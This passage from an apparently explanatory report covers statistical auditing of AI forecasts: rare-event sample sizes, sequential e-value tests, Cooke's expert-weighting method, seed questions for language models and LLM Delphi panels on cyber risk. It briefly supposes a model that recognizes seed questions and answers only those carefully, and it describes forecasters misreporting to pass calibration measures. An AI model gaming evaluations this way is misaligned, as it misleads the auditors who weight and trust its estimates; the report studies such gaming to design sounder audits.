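|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 150 | 75 | 90 |
| 10% | 20% | 70 | 7 | 14 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 | 8 | 16 |
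| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 20 | 10 |

What matters for rare events is the number of events and not the number of questions. To detect a doubled risk, the auditor needs a list long enough to produce about 16 events, so a risk that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many questions. The last row shows that an AI that overstates a 0.5% risk as 1% is harder to catch than one that understates a 2% risk as 1%. (These are slight underestimates, because events come in whole numbers. With 800 questions, the auditor has to wait for 14 events to keep false accusations below 5%, and the test then detects the doubled risk only 73% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 900 questions.)

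If no events happen, an auditor can use the rule of three, restated in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026). After about 3/r independent questions without an event, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. That means about 300 questions for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

Real sets of questions are often much smaller. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tested whether language models forecast better after discussion, used the 202 yes/no questions that had settled in a Metaculus tournament. Even if an AI had put 1% on all 202, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a true rate of 2% only about one time in five. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether the errors of language models spread to human forecasters, used 179 questions for one of its tests. By its calculation, the test had 23% power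 to detect an effect of the observed size and would have needed about 500 questions for 80% power. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day but have the same difficulty with extremes. *Radar Maxima* (2025) found that a full year of forecasts allowed only a limited check for rain above 5 millimetres an hour, and a weaker one for heavier rain.

Asking a language model to judge the forecasts doesn't reduce the number of outcomes needed. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a short proof. A calibrated forecaster and a badly miscalibrated one can give the same answers to the same questions and differ only in the outcomes that follow. A judge that sees only the questions and answers must therefore give both the same grade, however capable it is.

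### Related questions count for less

The sample sizes above assume that one outcome carries no information about another. Forecasting questions often come in families, such as twenty questions about the same epidemic in different countries. If each family has m questions and any two outcomes within it have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of events grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the number of questions needed grows by the same factor. For families of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The auditor then needs about 2,300 questions instead of 800 to tell 1% from 2%, and about 23,000 instead of 8,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

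A correlation of 0.1 is considerable for rare events. If each event in a family has a 1% chance, one of them happening raises the chance of each of the others to about 11%. Twenty questions with this correlation provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones, and no number of them provides more than ten independent ones would. It is therefore better to ask about more epidemics than to add questions about the same one.

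An auditor who ignores the families will judge too many calibrated forecasters to be miscalibrated. With a factor of 2.9, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of roughly 17%. The correlation is hard to estimate when events are rare, so a cautious auditor might repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

### Testing while the outcomes arrive

Outcomes usually arrive over months, and an auditor will want to test the forecasts before the last one is in. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months and stops to test it, the result isn't valid, but if she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half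 of the year and the full sample may look fine.

Their solution is the e-value, which works like a bet against the forecaster. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the version for yes/no events. A sceptic starts with $1. For each question, the AI states a probability p and the sceptic names another probability, q, before the outcome is known. The sceptic's money is then multiplied by

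- q/p, if the event happens;
- (1 − q)/(1 − p), if it does not.

If p is right, the expected multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every outcome and reject calibration as soon as the sceptic has $20. The sceptic's money is also the Bayes factor between the two sets of probabilities.

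Suppose the AI always says 1% and the sceptic always bets on 2%. Each event doubles the sceptic's money, and each non-event reduces it by about 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the sceptic needs roughly 800 questions on average to reach $20, about as many as the fixed test. But the auditor can stop early if the evidence comes quickly and carry on if it doesn't.

Choosing q is difficult. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sceptic who bets on 2% will lose money even though the AI is miscalibrated. Henzi and colleagues learn q by fitting a monotone curve to one half of the data and bet on the other half, which reduces the test's power somewhat. In their simulations, the test rejected calibrated forecasts at most 1% of the time, well below the permitted 5%, but it missed more real faults than the standard test, which groups forecasts into bins. The standard test's result, however, can depend on the choice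 of bins. On one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, its p-value ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have chosen the bins to get either verdict.

Long-range forecasts need a further correction because the AI makes new forecasts before it learns the outcomes of the old ones. Suppose it forecasts every month what will happen twelve months later. Arnold and colleagues split such forecasts into twelve sequences, one for each calendar month, so that each outcome in a sequence arrives before the next forecast in that sequence. The sceptic bets on each sequence separately, and the auditor averages the highest amount each has reached so far. For a horizon of h periods, the $20 threshold is multiplied by 2.718 × ln h, which makes it about $135 for twelve periods.

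### Testing many forecasters at once

If an auditor tests 500 calibrated forecasters at the 5% level, about 25 will fail by chance. Real analyses can be this large, and one discussed later covers 527 forecasters. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each of the 500 forecasters at the 0.01% level keeps the chance of even one false accusation below 5%. With e-values, the threshold rises from $20 to $10,000.

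With this correction, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Telling 1% from 2% at the 0.01% level with 80% power takes about 2,400 questions per forecaster by the formula above, three times as many as for a single test. All 500 forecasters can answer the same questions. The auditor must count every test, including those of discarded prompts and earlier versions of a system, because a developer who tries 500 prompts and publishes the best-calibrated one has selected partly for luck.

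### Passing the test without knowing anything

However much data we have, a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) credit a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid with proposing calibration as a criterion for probability forecasts. Dawid proved that people with coherent beliefs who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

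An opponent who controls the weather and knows a forecaster's method can make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points, whatever fixed method the forecaster uses. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to prevent it. One of the simpler methods that followed uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose it has rained on 35% of the days with a forecast of 30%, but on only 36% of the days with a forecast of 40%. The forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random. If it rains, the record gets worse if the forecaster picked 30% and better if they picked 40%, and if it stays dry the reverse happens. With suitable odds, the expected effects nearly cancel, whatever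 the opponent does. Such a pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists unless some forecast already matches its record exactly, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days.

According to *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), Foster and Vohra's method keeps the total calibration error over T forecasts to the order of T^(2/3), even if an opponent chooses the outcomes in response to past forecasts. The average error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many forecasts. This means a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a long enough calibration test. The method relies on seeing earlier outcomes, so an auditor can block it by collecting all the forecasts before any outcome is known.

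### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the probabilities can sometimes lower the ECE by misreporting them. Haghtalab and colleagues describe rounds of three questions, about a fair coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 rounds, the coin will probably not have landed heads exactly 50 times, so the ECE is about 0.013 on average. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin, but then misreports one of the other two probabilities. If the coin lands heads, they say 50% for the event that certainly won't happen, and if it lands tails, they say 50% for the one that certainly will. Exactly half of the events given 50% then happen, so the ECE is zero.

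Collecting all the forecasts in advance stops these repairs, but a forecaster can still misreport more crudely, by giving every event the same probability. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. If an honest forecaster gives every event a slightly different probability and the auditor doesn't group the forecasts into bins, each forecast is compared with a single outcome, so the ECE is at least 0.33. Someone who says 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero. They prove that under every calibration measure known at the time, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never makes the result worse.

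They also construct a measure without this flaw. It splits the forecasts into those below and those above a random cutoff between 0 and 1. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible cutoffs. The measure rewards honesty for much the same reason as the Brier score. Its expected value is a miscalibration term, which is zero for honest forecasts, plus a variance that no report can change, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the cutoff divides them.

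Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive between forecasts, a forecaster can sometimes score better by reporting falsely under any measure that can tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for each of n fair coin flips, all of them land tails, and everyone knows that the next n will land heads. An honest forecaster now switches to 100%, which leaves a record of n forecasts of 50% without a single head. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% ends up looking perfectly calibrated, because half of the 2n flips land heads. Such histories are very rare, so the expected gain from lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which honesty is very nearly optimal by ignoring small errors that could be luck and adding a lightly weighted Brier score.

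A proper score solves part of the problem because it penalizes these tricks. In the example with questions in threes, the honest forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.083 and the strategic one 0.167. But a proper score can't replace a calibration measure, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25. An auditor can rank forecasters by the proper score and use the calibration measure to find out what is wrong with their forecasts. If forecasters had to meet an ECE threshold, they would again have a reason to misreport.

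A proper score can also need many questions to distinguish honest forecasts from saying 50% every time. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%. A one-sided 5% test needs roughly 700 independent questions to detect that difference with 80% power.

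## How structured expert elicitation tests experts on questions with known answers

The tests in the last section all need outcomes, which latent quantities never produce. Risk analysts had this problem with human experts long before AI, and they developed structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, recording and combining experts' probability judgements. Some procedures try to improve the judgements through feedback and discussion. Cooke's classical model instead tests each expert on seed questions, which have known answers, and gives more weight to the experts who do well.

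### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, the experts never have to meet. Each fills in a questionnaire, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the extreme ones. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a senior expert to dominate. But experts may converge because they read a good argument or only because they saw the group's median, and it is impossible to tell which from the final answers alone.

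In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research the question and answer it privately, discuss one another's anonymous answers, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically, without requiring the experts to agree.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to produce one distribution that the whole group accepts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how the experts first practise on a toy problem and declare their interests and their evidence. Each expert then gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows the curves to the group. After a discussion, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing that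 discussion, so they don't have to give up their own views. The facilitator then explains what the agreed curve implies, and the group can still change it.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's method on ten questions about motor neurone disease. SHELF had the best log loss, 34.9, compared with 36.3 for Cooke's method, 37.3 for a simple average and 40.2 for the best individual. Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. The evidence is weak because the study had only three experts. They had also answered the same questions alone before discussing them, so part of SHELF's advantage may come from a second try.

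### Choosing seed questions

Williams and colleagues pass on the recommendation that seeds should preferably be predictions rather than questions about the past, and should come from the expert's own field rather than a neighbouring one. For a risk model of cyberattacks, a good seed might be the number of incidents a national agency will report next quarter. The number it reported in 2019 would be a worse seed, because some experts may remember it.

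Results on seed questions give little reason to trust untested experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

### The calibration score

In the classical model, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every seed. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, to which the expert implicitly assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, from lowest to highest. With 20 seeds, a calibrated expert should expect one true value in the lowest bin, nine in each of the two middle bins, and one in the highest.

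Write N for the number of seeds, pₖ for the stated probability of bin k, and sₖ for the share of true values that fall in it. The test statistic, as given by Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

An empty bin adds nothing to T. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a T at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

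Suppose the true values fall into the bins 3, 7, 7 and 3 times. The shares are 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, so the sum is

2 × 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.45) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

Multiplying the first expert's sum by 2N = 40 gives a T of about 6.1 and a calibration score of about 0.10. The second expert's counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 give a sum of 0.751, a T of 30.0 and a score of about 0.000001. The first expert's 90% intervals contain 14 of the 20 true values, and the second expert's contain 8.

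| True values in the four bins | What is wrong | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | intervals perhaps too wide | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | intervals too narrow | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | medians too low | 8.7 | 0.03 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | intervals far too narrow | 30.0 | 0.000001 |

With so few seeds, the score penalizes excessive caution only weakly. An expert whose intervals are absurdly wide still gets 0.24 if half the true values fall above the medians. The score also depends on the number of seeds. With 40 seeds and counts of 6, 14, 14 and 6, the shares are the same as in the third row, but the score falls from 0.10 to 0.006. To compare experts from studies of different sizes, Cooke therefore calculates both scores with the smaller study's number of seeds.

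### The information score and the weights

The information score rewards narrow intervals. For each seed, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If bin k covers a share rₖ of this range, the expert's information on that seed is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), and the score is the average over all seeds. Suppose the extended range runs from −10 to 110. Quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 give 0.37, quantiles of 35, 50 and 65 give 0.95, and quantiles of 45, 50 and 55 give 1.92. The true value affects the score only through the range, so an expert can score highly with narrow intervals that miss the true values.

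An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration dominates the product. If the expert with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 has an information score of 0.37, and the one with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 has 1.92, the first still gets about 15,000 times the weight of the second. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

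For each question, the panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst scores this average on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the highest product of calibration and information. Experts below the cut-off get no weight. In a common variant, the weights differ from question to question, so an expert who knows little about a question and gives a wide interval counts for less on it.

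### In what sense the method rewards honesty

The calibration score alone is not a proper scoring rule. An honest and perfectly calibrated expert gets about 0.5 on average, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the hypothesis is true, while a dishonest expert can guarantee a 1. Suppose all 20 true values lie between zero and a million. The expert puts all three quantiles above a million on one question and below zero on another. On nine questions, the expert puts the 5% quantile below zero and the other two above a million. On the last nine, the expert puts the 5% and 50% quantiles below zero and the 95% quantile above a million. The numbers of true values in the four intervals are then exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1, although the expert knows nothing about the subject. The expert can also get a high information score by placing quantiles on the same side of the range very close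 together.

Cooke proved a weaker property for the weights. In the long run, experts maximize their expected weight only if they really expect 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values to fall in the four bins. The proof requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its value. It also doesn't rule out the trick above, because it concerns average frequencies over all the questions, and the dishonest expert correctly expects those frequencies. An analyst who reads the answers would notice the trick at once, but a program that scores thousands of answers from a language model might not detect it. The pinball loss, which grades each quantile separately, would penalize it heavily.

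Colson and Cooke argue against scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores. If an expert gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, each toss gets the same score whether it lands heads or tails. The total is therefore the same after 100 heads in 100 tosses as after 50, even though after 100 heads the expert is almost certainly wrong. This is a reason to use a calibration measure alongside a proper score, as the last section suggested.

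### Do the weights help on new questions?

On the seeds that set the weights, Cooke's method beat a simple average in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence about how it would perform on new questions, because the weights and the cut-off were chosen to fit those seeds. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the panel on the removed seed. Cooke's method beat a simple average in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to Cooke's method would occur about 21% of the time.

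Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. If experts are weighted by the probability they gave to the results, they get equal weight and the panel's forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Over ten tosses, removing each in turn makes the panel's combined probability for the results about 90 times lower than it should be. The bias is real, but the example also shows that a single observation can change the weights substantially when there are few seeds.

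Colson and Cooke divided each study's seed questions into a training set and a test set in every possible way. The studies had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 seed questions. With 80% of the seed questions used for training, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke put the probability of such a result at 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. In one study, on surgery in San Diego, equal weights did better at every size of training set.

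On new seed questions, the performance-weighted panels averaged a calibration score 75% as high as that of the equally weighted panels, but about twice the information. They score higher when the two measures are multiplied, because doubling the information then offsets halving the calibration score. Someone who needs a usable range for a budget may accept that trade-off. Equal weighting may be safer for catastrophic risks, where intervals that are too narrow can hide the danger.

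### Seeds that share a shock

Related questions distort Cooke's p-value, just as they distort the tests in the last section. If many of the seed questions are about terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year, and violence surges everywhere, an expert who would be calibrated over many years gets a very low score.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used simulations to measure how often perfectly calibrated experts score badly because the seed questions are dependent. With 30 moderately dependent seeds, 26% of these experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. With 100 strongly dependent seeds, 68% did. Adding seeds of the same kind made these wrongly low scores more common. Calleo's corrected score reduced the two rates to 8% and 9%.

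The simplest form of the correction replaces N in the formula with an effective number of seeds. In one study of oil markets and economic growth, Calleo estimated that 20 seeds carried as much information as about 11 independent ones. With 11 instead of 20, the expert with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 would score 0.34 instead of 0.10. The expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 would score about 0.0009 instead of one in a million, and would still clearly fail. Existing software lets analysts reduce N by hand, but analysts had no statistical basis for choosing how much to reduce it.

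The effective number of seeds is hard to estimate. If most true values lie above every expert's median, the experts may share a bias or the year may have been unusual, and we can't tell which from one set of seeds. Calleo's estimate for the oil study ranges from about 8 to 14 depending on the assumptions. But shared shocks can't explain most of the failures in the published record. In 45 studies, 75% of 453 experts scored below 0.05, and 53% still would if the effective number of seeds were half the actual number in every study.

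Correcting the scores did not improve the panels' forecasts in the simulations. In a panel where half the experts were miscalibrated and the seed questions were strongly dependent, weighting experts by their corrected scores reduced the loss on new questions to 86% of the loss under equal weights, while weighting by ordinary scores reduced it to 83%. Neither set of weights had a cut-off, and with an optimized cut-off the advantage over equal weights nearly disappeared. The correction is therefore useful for judging an individual expert, but these simulations give no reason to expect it to improve the combined forecast.

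Shared shocks also weaken the evidence from cross-validation. If an analyst divides related seeds at random between the training and test sets, the same surge affects both, so an expert who happened to expect it gets more weight and then does well again on the test. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds together, which the splits behind the 26 successes in 33 studies did not do.

### Seeds for language models

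A language model can take the same test, but its seed questions need stricter conditions because the answers may have leaked into its training data. A model that has partly memorized the answers can give very narrow intervals that still contain them. If all 20 true values fall inside its intervals, ten on each side of the medians, the model gets a respectable calibration score of 0.24, a very high information score, and probably most of the weight. That weight would be unjustified for latent quantities, which have no answers to memorize.

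Seed questions should be about values that became known only after the model's training data ends, and the auditor has to switch off the model's search tool or restrict it to documents from before the answer came out. The safest seed questions are about figures that nobody has published yet, such as next month's count of reported ransomware attacks. If the developer updates the model, the auditor needs new seed questions whose answers came out after the new training data ends.

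Models can answer more test questions than human experts because they don't get tired. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, far more than a busy neurologist will provide. A model can answer that many in an afternoon, if enough suitable questions exist. But Cooke's calibration score works badly with so many seed questions. A model whose 90% intervals contain 86% of the true values, with the misses balanced, scores 0.66 on 100 seeds and 0.001 on 1,000. Since small faults push the score towards zero, a slightly better model could end up with all the weight. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the scores with a smaller N, the number of seeds in the formula.

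Several instances of one model are not independent experts, because they have the same training and largely the same errors. Twenty instances that agree therefore provide little more evidence than one. They can also distort the weights. If a panel has five instances of one model and one instance of another, and all six score equally well, the first model gets five sixths of the weight only because the analyst ran it more often. It is better to average the instances of each model before weighting the models. Calleo's correction doesn't help, because it deals with dependence between questions, not between experts.

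Different models can share errors, as human experts do. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or more between experts. An auditor can estimate such correlations from errors on the seed questions. This matters for the LLM panels that researchers have used to estimate cyber risk and sea-level rise.

### Weighting several language models by their record

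*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested whether seed questions can show which language models to trust. It used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Each model assigned a probability to every option. Zheng and Zhang used a random 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as the test, and averaged the results over five such splits.

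They call their method Cooke weighting, but it uses neither Cooke's calibration score nor his information score. A model's weight in each subject is proportional to the exponential of its average log score on the seed questions, which equals the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers. These weights vary much less between models than Cooke's do. On MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a log loss of 0.33 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.96, and under the formula a gap of that size gives the better model less than twice the weight.

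Zheng and Zhang compared this rule with a majority vote, an equal average, weights based on accuracy in each subject, and log-score weights that are the same for all subjects. With seven models of mixed quality, the results on MMLU-Pro were as follows (the Brier score here adds the squared errors for all options):

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 88.0% | 0.601 | 0.231 | 0.144 |
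| Majority vote | 84.2% | 0.645 | 0.259 | 0.074 |
| Equal average | 83.8% | 0.636 | 0.277 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy weights by subject | 85.3% | 0.613 | 0.264 | 0.170 |
| Log-score weights, same for all subjects | 87.0% | 0.583 | 0.246 | 0.178 |
| Log-score weights by subject | 87.8% | 0.558 | 0.231 | 0.173 |

Weighting by subject clearly beat the equal average, but it was no more accurate than the best model alone. It had the best log loss, but its expected calibration error was more than twice that of the majority vote and slightly worse than that of the equal average. A likely reason is that averaging forecasts that disagree makes the result too cautious, and reweighting the models doesn't fix this. On the easier MMLU, the weighted panel reached 94.3% accuracy, versus 93.5% for Claude alone and 92.1% for the equal average. With a panel of only three strong models, the methods differed little,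 and on MMLU the majority vote was slightly ahead.

The weights helped most when Zheng and Zhang added unreliable models to the panel. These artificial experts answered at random, always picked the same option, or put high probability on a wrong answer. As their share grew, the majority vote got much worse and the equal average declined steadily, while the methods that used seeds declined less. Separate weights for each subject were little better here than a single weight per model, because the artificial experts were bad at every subject.

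Separate weights for each subject mattered more when the experts' faults were confined to one subject. In one test, three real models shared a panel with five artificial experts that were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on the economics questions was 88.9% with separate log-score weights for each subject, 84.7% with the same log-score weights for all subjects, 71.6% with a majority vote and 67.4% with an equal average. Separate weights need enough seed questions. With only five per subject, they gave the original seven-model panel an accuracy of 85.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.5% for a single weight per model. With fifty per subject, the accuracies were 87.4% for separate weights and 86.8% for single weights.

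These results show that seeds can expose models that are consistently unreliable. They are weaker evidence about risk forecasts, because the questions test existing knowledge. MMLU has also been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The seeds and the test questions came from the same exams, whereas a risk analyst has to use weights from questions with known answers on questions without them. The artificial experts also behaved the same way on both sets, but a model that recognized the seeds and answered only those carefully would have kept its full weight.

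## Testing AI estimates of risks that have no observable outcome

A risk model of ransomware may need the probability that a criminal group breaks into a mid-sized company with the help of an AI that can solve a certain hacking exercise. Suppose an LLM panel puts this probability at 40%. In practice, an auditor can't compare the 40% with the share of such attacks that succeed, because most failed attacks go unreported, criminals don't disclose which AI they used, and the AI in question may not exist yet. The 40% also depends on assumptions about the attacker and the target, and a real attack may fail because the company was better defended than assumed.

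Risk modellers could avoid the problem if they could calculate risk directly from an AI's measured capabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls such a link desirable but relies on expert elicitation instead, as the nuclear industry does. A risk model often has tens of parameters, and the experts have to estimate each one for five levels of AI capability.

Getting estimates of these risks from human experts is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, note that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. When they repeated one published study with an LLM panel, it took five minutes and cost $1.69. Since nobody can score the resulting estimates against outcomes, they test whether the panel can predict similar quantities that can be measured, and whether its estimates move in the right direction when it gets relevant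 evidence. They treat failure on either test as disqualifying, but agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong too.

### Predicting benchmark results

The panel consists of five instances of a language model, each told to answer as a different expert: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a range and reasons. In the full procedure, they then revise their answers as in the Delphi method, with another instance of the model replacing the human facilitator.

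Lorenz and Fritz used the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks as their measurable quantities. An agent here is a language model with a program that lets it run commands on a computer, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Cybench has results for 20 agents on 40 hacking exercises, BountyBench for 10 agents at detecting, exploiting and repairing 40 real vulnerabilities, and CyberGym for 23 agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities. Lorenz and Fritz used the success rates as seed questions, described in the last section, by hiding one rate at a time, showing the panel all the others with descriptions of the agents, and asking for the missing rate.

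The table shows the results for the two frontier models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points. The last column shows the average error from always guessing the mean of the other rates.

| Benchmark | Model | Correlation with true rates | Average error | ECE | Average error of guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
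| BountyBench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 20.0 |
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 16.7 |
| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 16.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the figures may not describe current systems. Lorenz and Fritz also tested three models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as the frontier models, but Llama 4 Maverick had an average error of 10.8 points on Cybench.

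The ECE is smaller than the average error because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Lorenz and Fritz compared the ECEs with simulations of a perfectly calibrated panel. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each success rate comes from only 40 tasks, such a panel could easily have an ECE as large as those in the table. On CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks per agent, it would rarely have an ECE above 0.6 points, so both models have a small but real calibration error there.

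The models might have memorized the Cybench results, since an early version of the benchmark came out before their training data ended. So Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the success rates without showing them any other results. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, three to four times as large as in the main test. In the main test, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points on agents whose results appeared after the training data ended, only slightly higher than for all agents. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain much of the panel's accuracy.

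### Withholding the names

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether the estimates respond to evidence by removing the names of the agents and the benchmark, which left the panel with a list of numbers. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30.

A panel that knows nothing about the agents will tend to get a negative correlation, so a negative result doesn't mean that the panel had the ranking backwards. Hiding an agent with a high success rate slightly lowers the average of the remaining rates, and hiding one with a low rate slightly raises it. Someone who always guesses that average therefore gets a correlation of exactly −1.

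The panel recovered most of its accuracy when it learned the agents' names, but a description of the benchmark alone made little difference. The panelists' reasons were consistent with this. One panelist, given only the numbers, noticed that they were spaced in rough steps and chose an estimate that fit the gap. Given the names, the same panelist ranked GPT-4o below two Claude models and above OpenAI's o3-mini, and estimated about 30%.

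This test shows that the panel uses relevant evidence when it is available. But for a latent quantity, an auditor can at most say in which direction a piece of evidence should move the estimate, not by how much.

### Ranges and disagreement

The panelists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. But a risk model needs a distribution for each quantity, and an analyst who treated the ranges as 90% intervals would badly understate the uncertainty. The lowest figure, 39%, is close to the result for the second expert in the last section, whose 90% intervals contained 8 of 20 true values.

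Disagreement between panelists is not a safe substitute, because mediation can remove most of it. On the questions from a ransomware study described below, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before mediation and 0.5 points afterwards, even though they had received only a summary of one another's views and no new evidence about ransomware. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at differences between models.

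The personas have little effect on the panel's estimates. In another study, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five experts with five copies of a generic "superforecaster", and the estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

The benchmark results also don't show that mediation improves the estimates, because the panelists in that test answered only once. The full procedure gives a risk analyst mediated estimates, and nobody measured their accuracy.

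### Two human panels that disagreed

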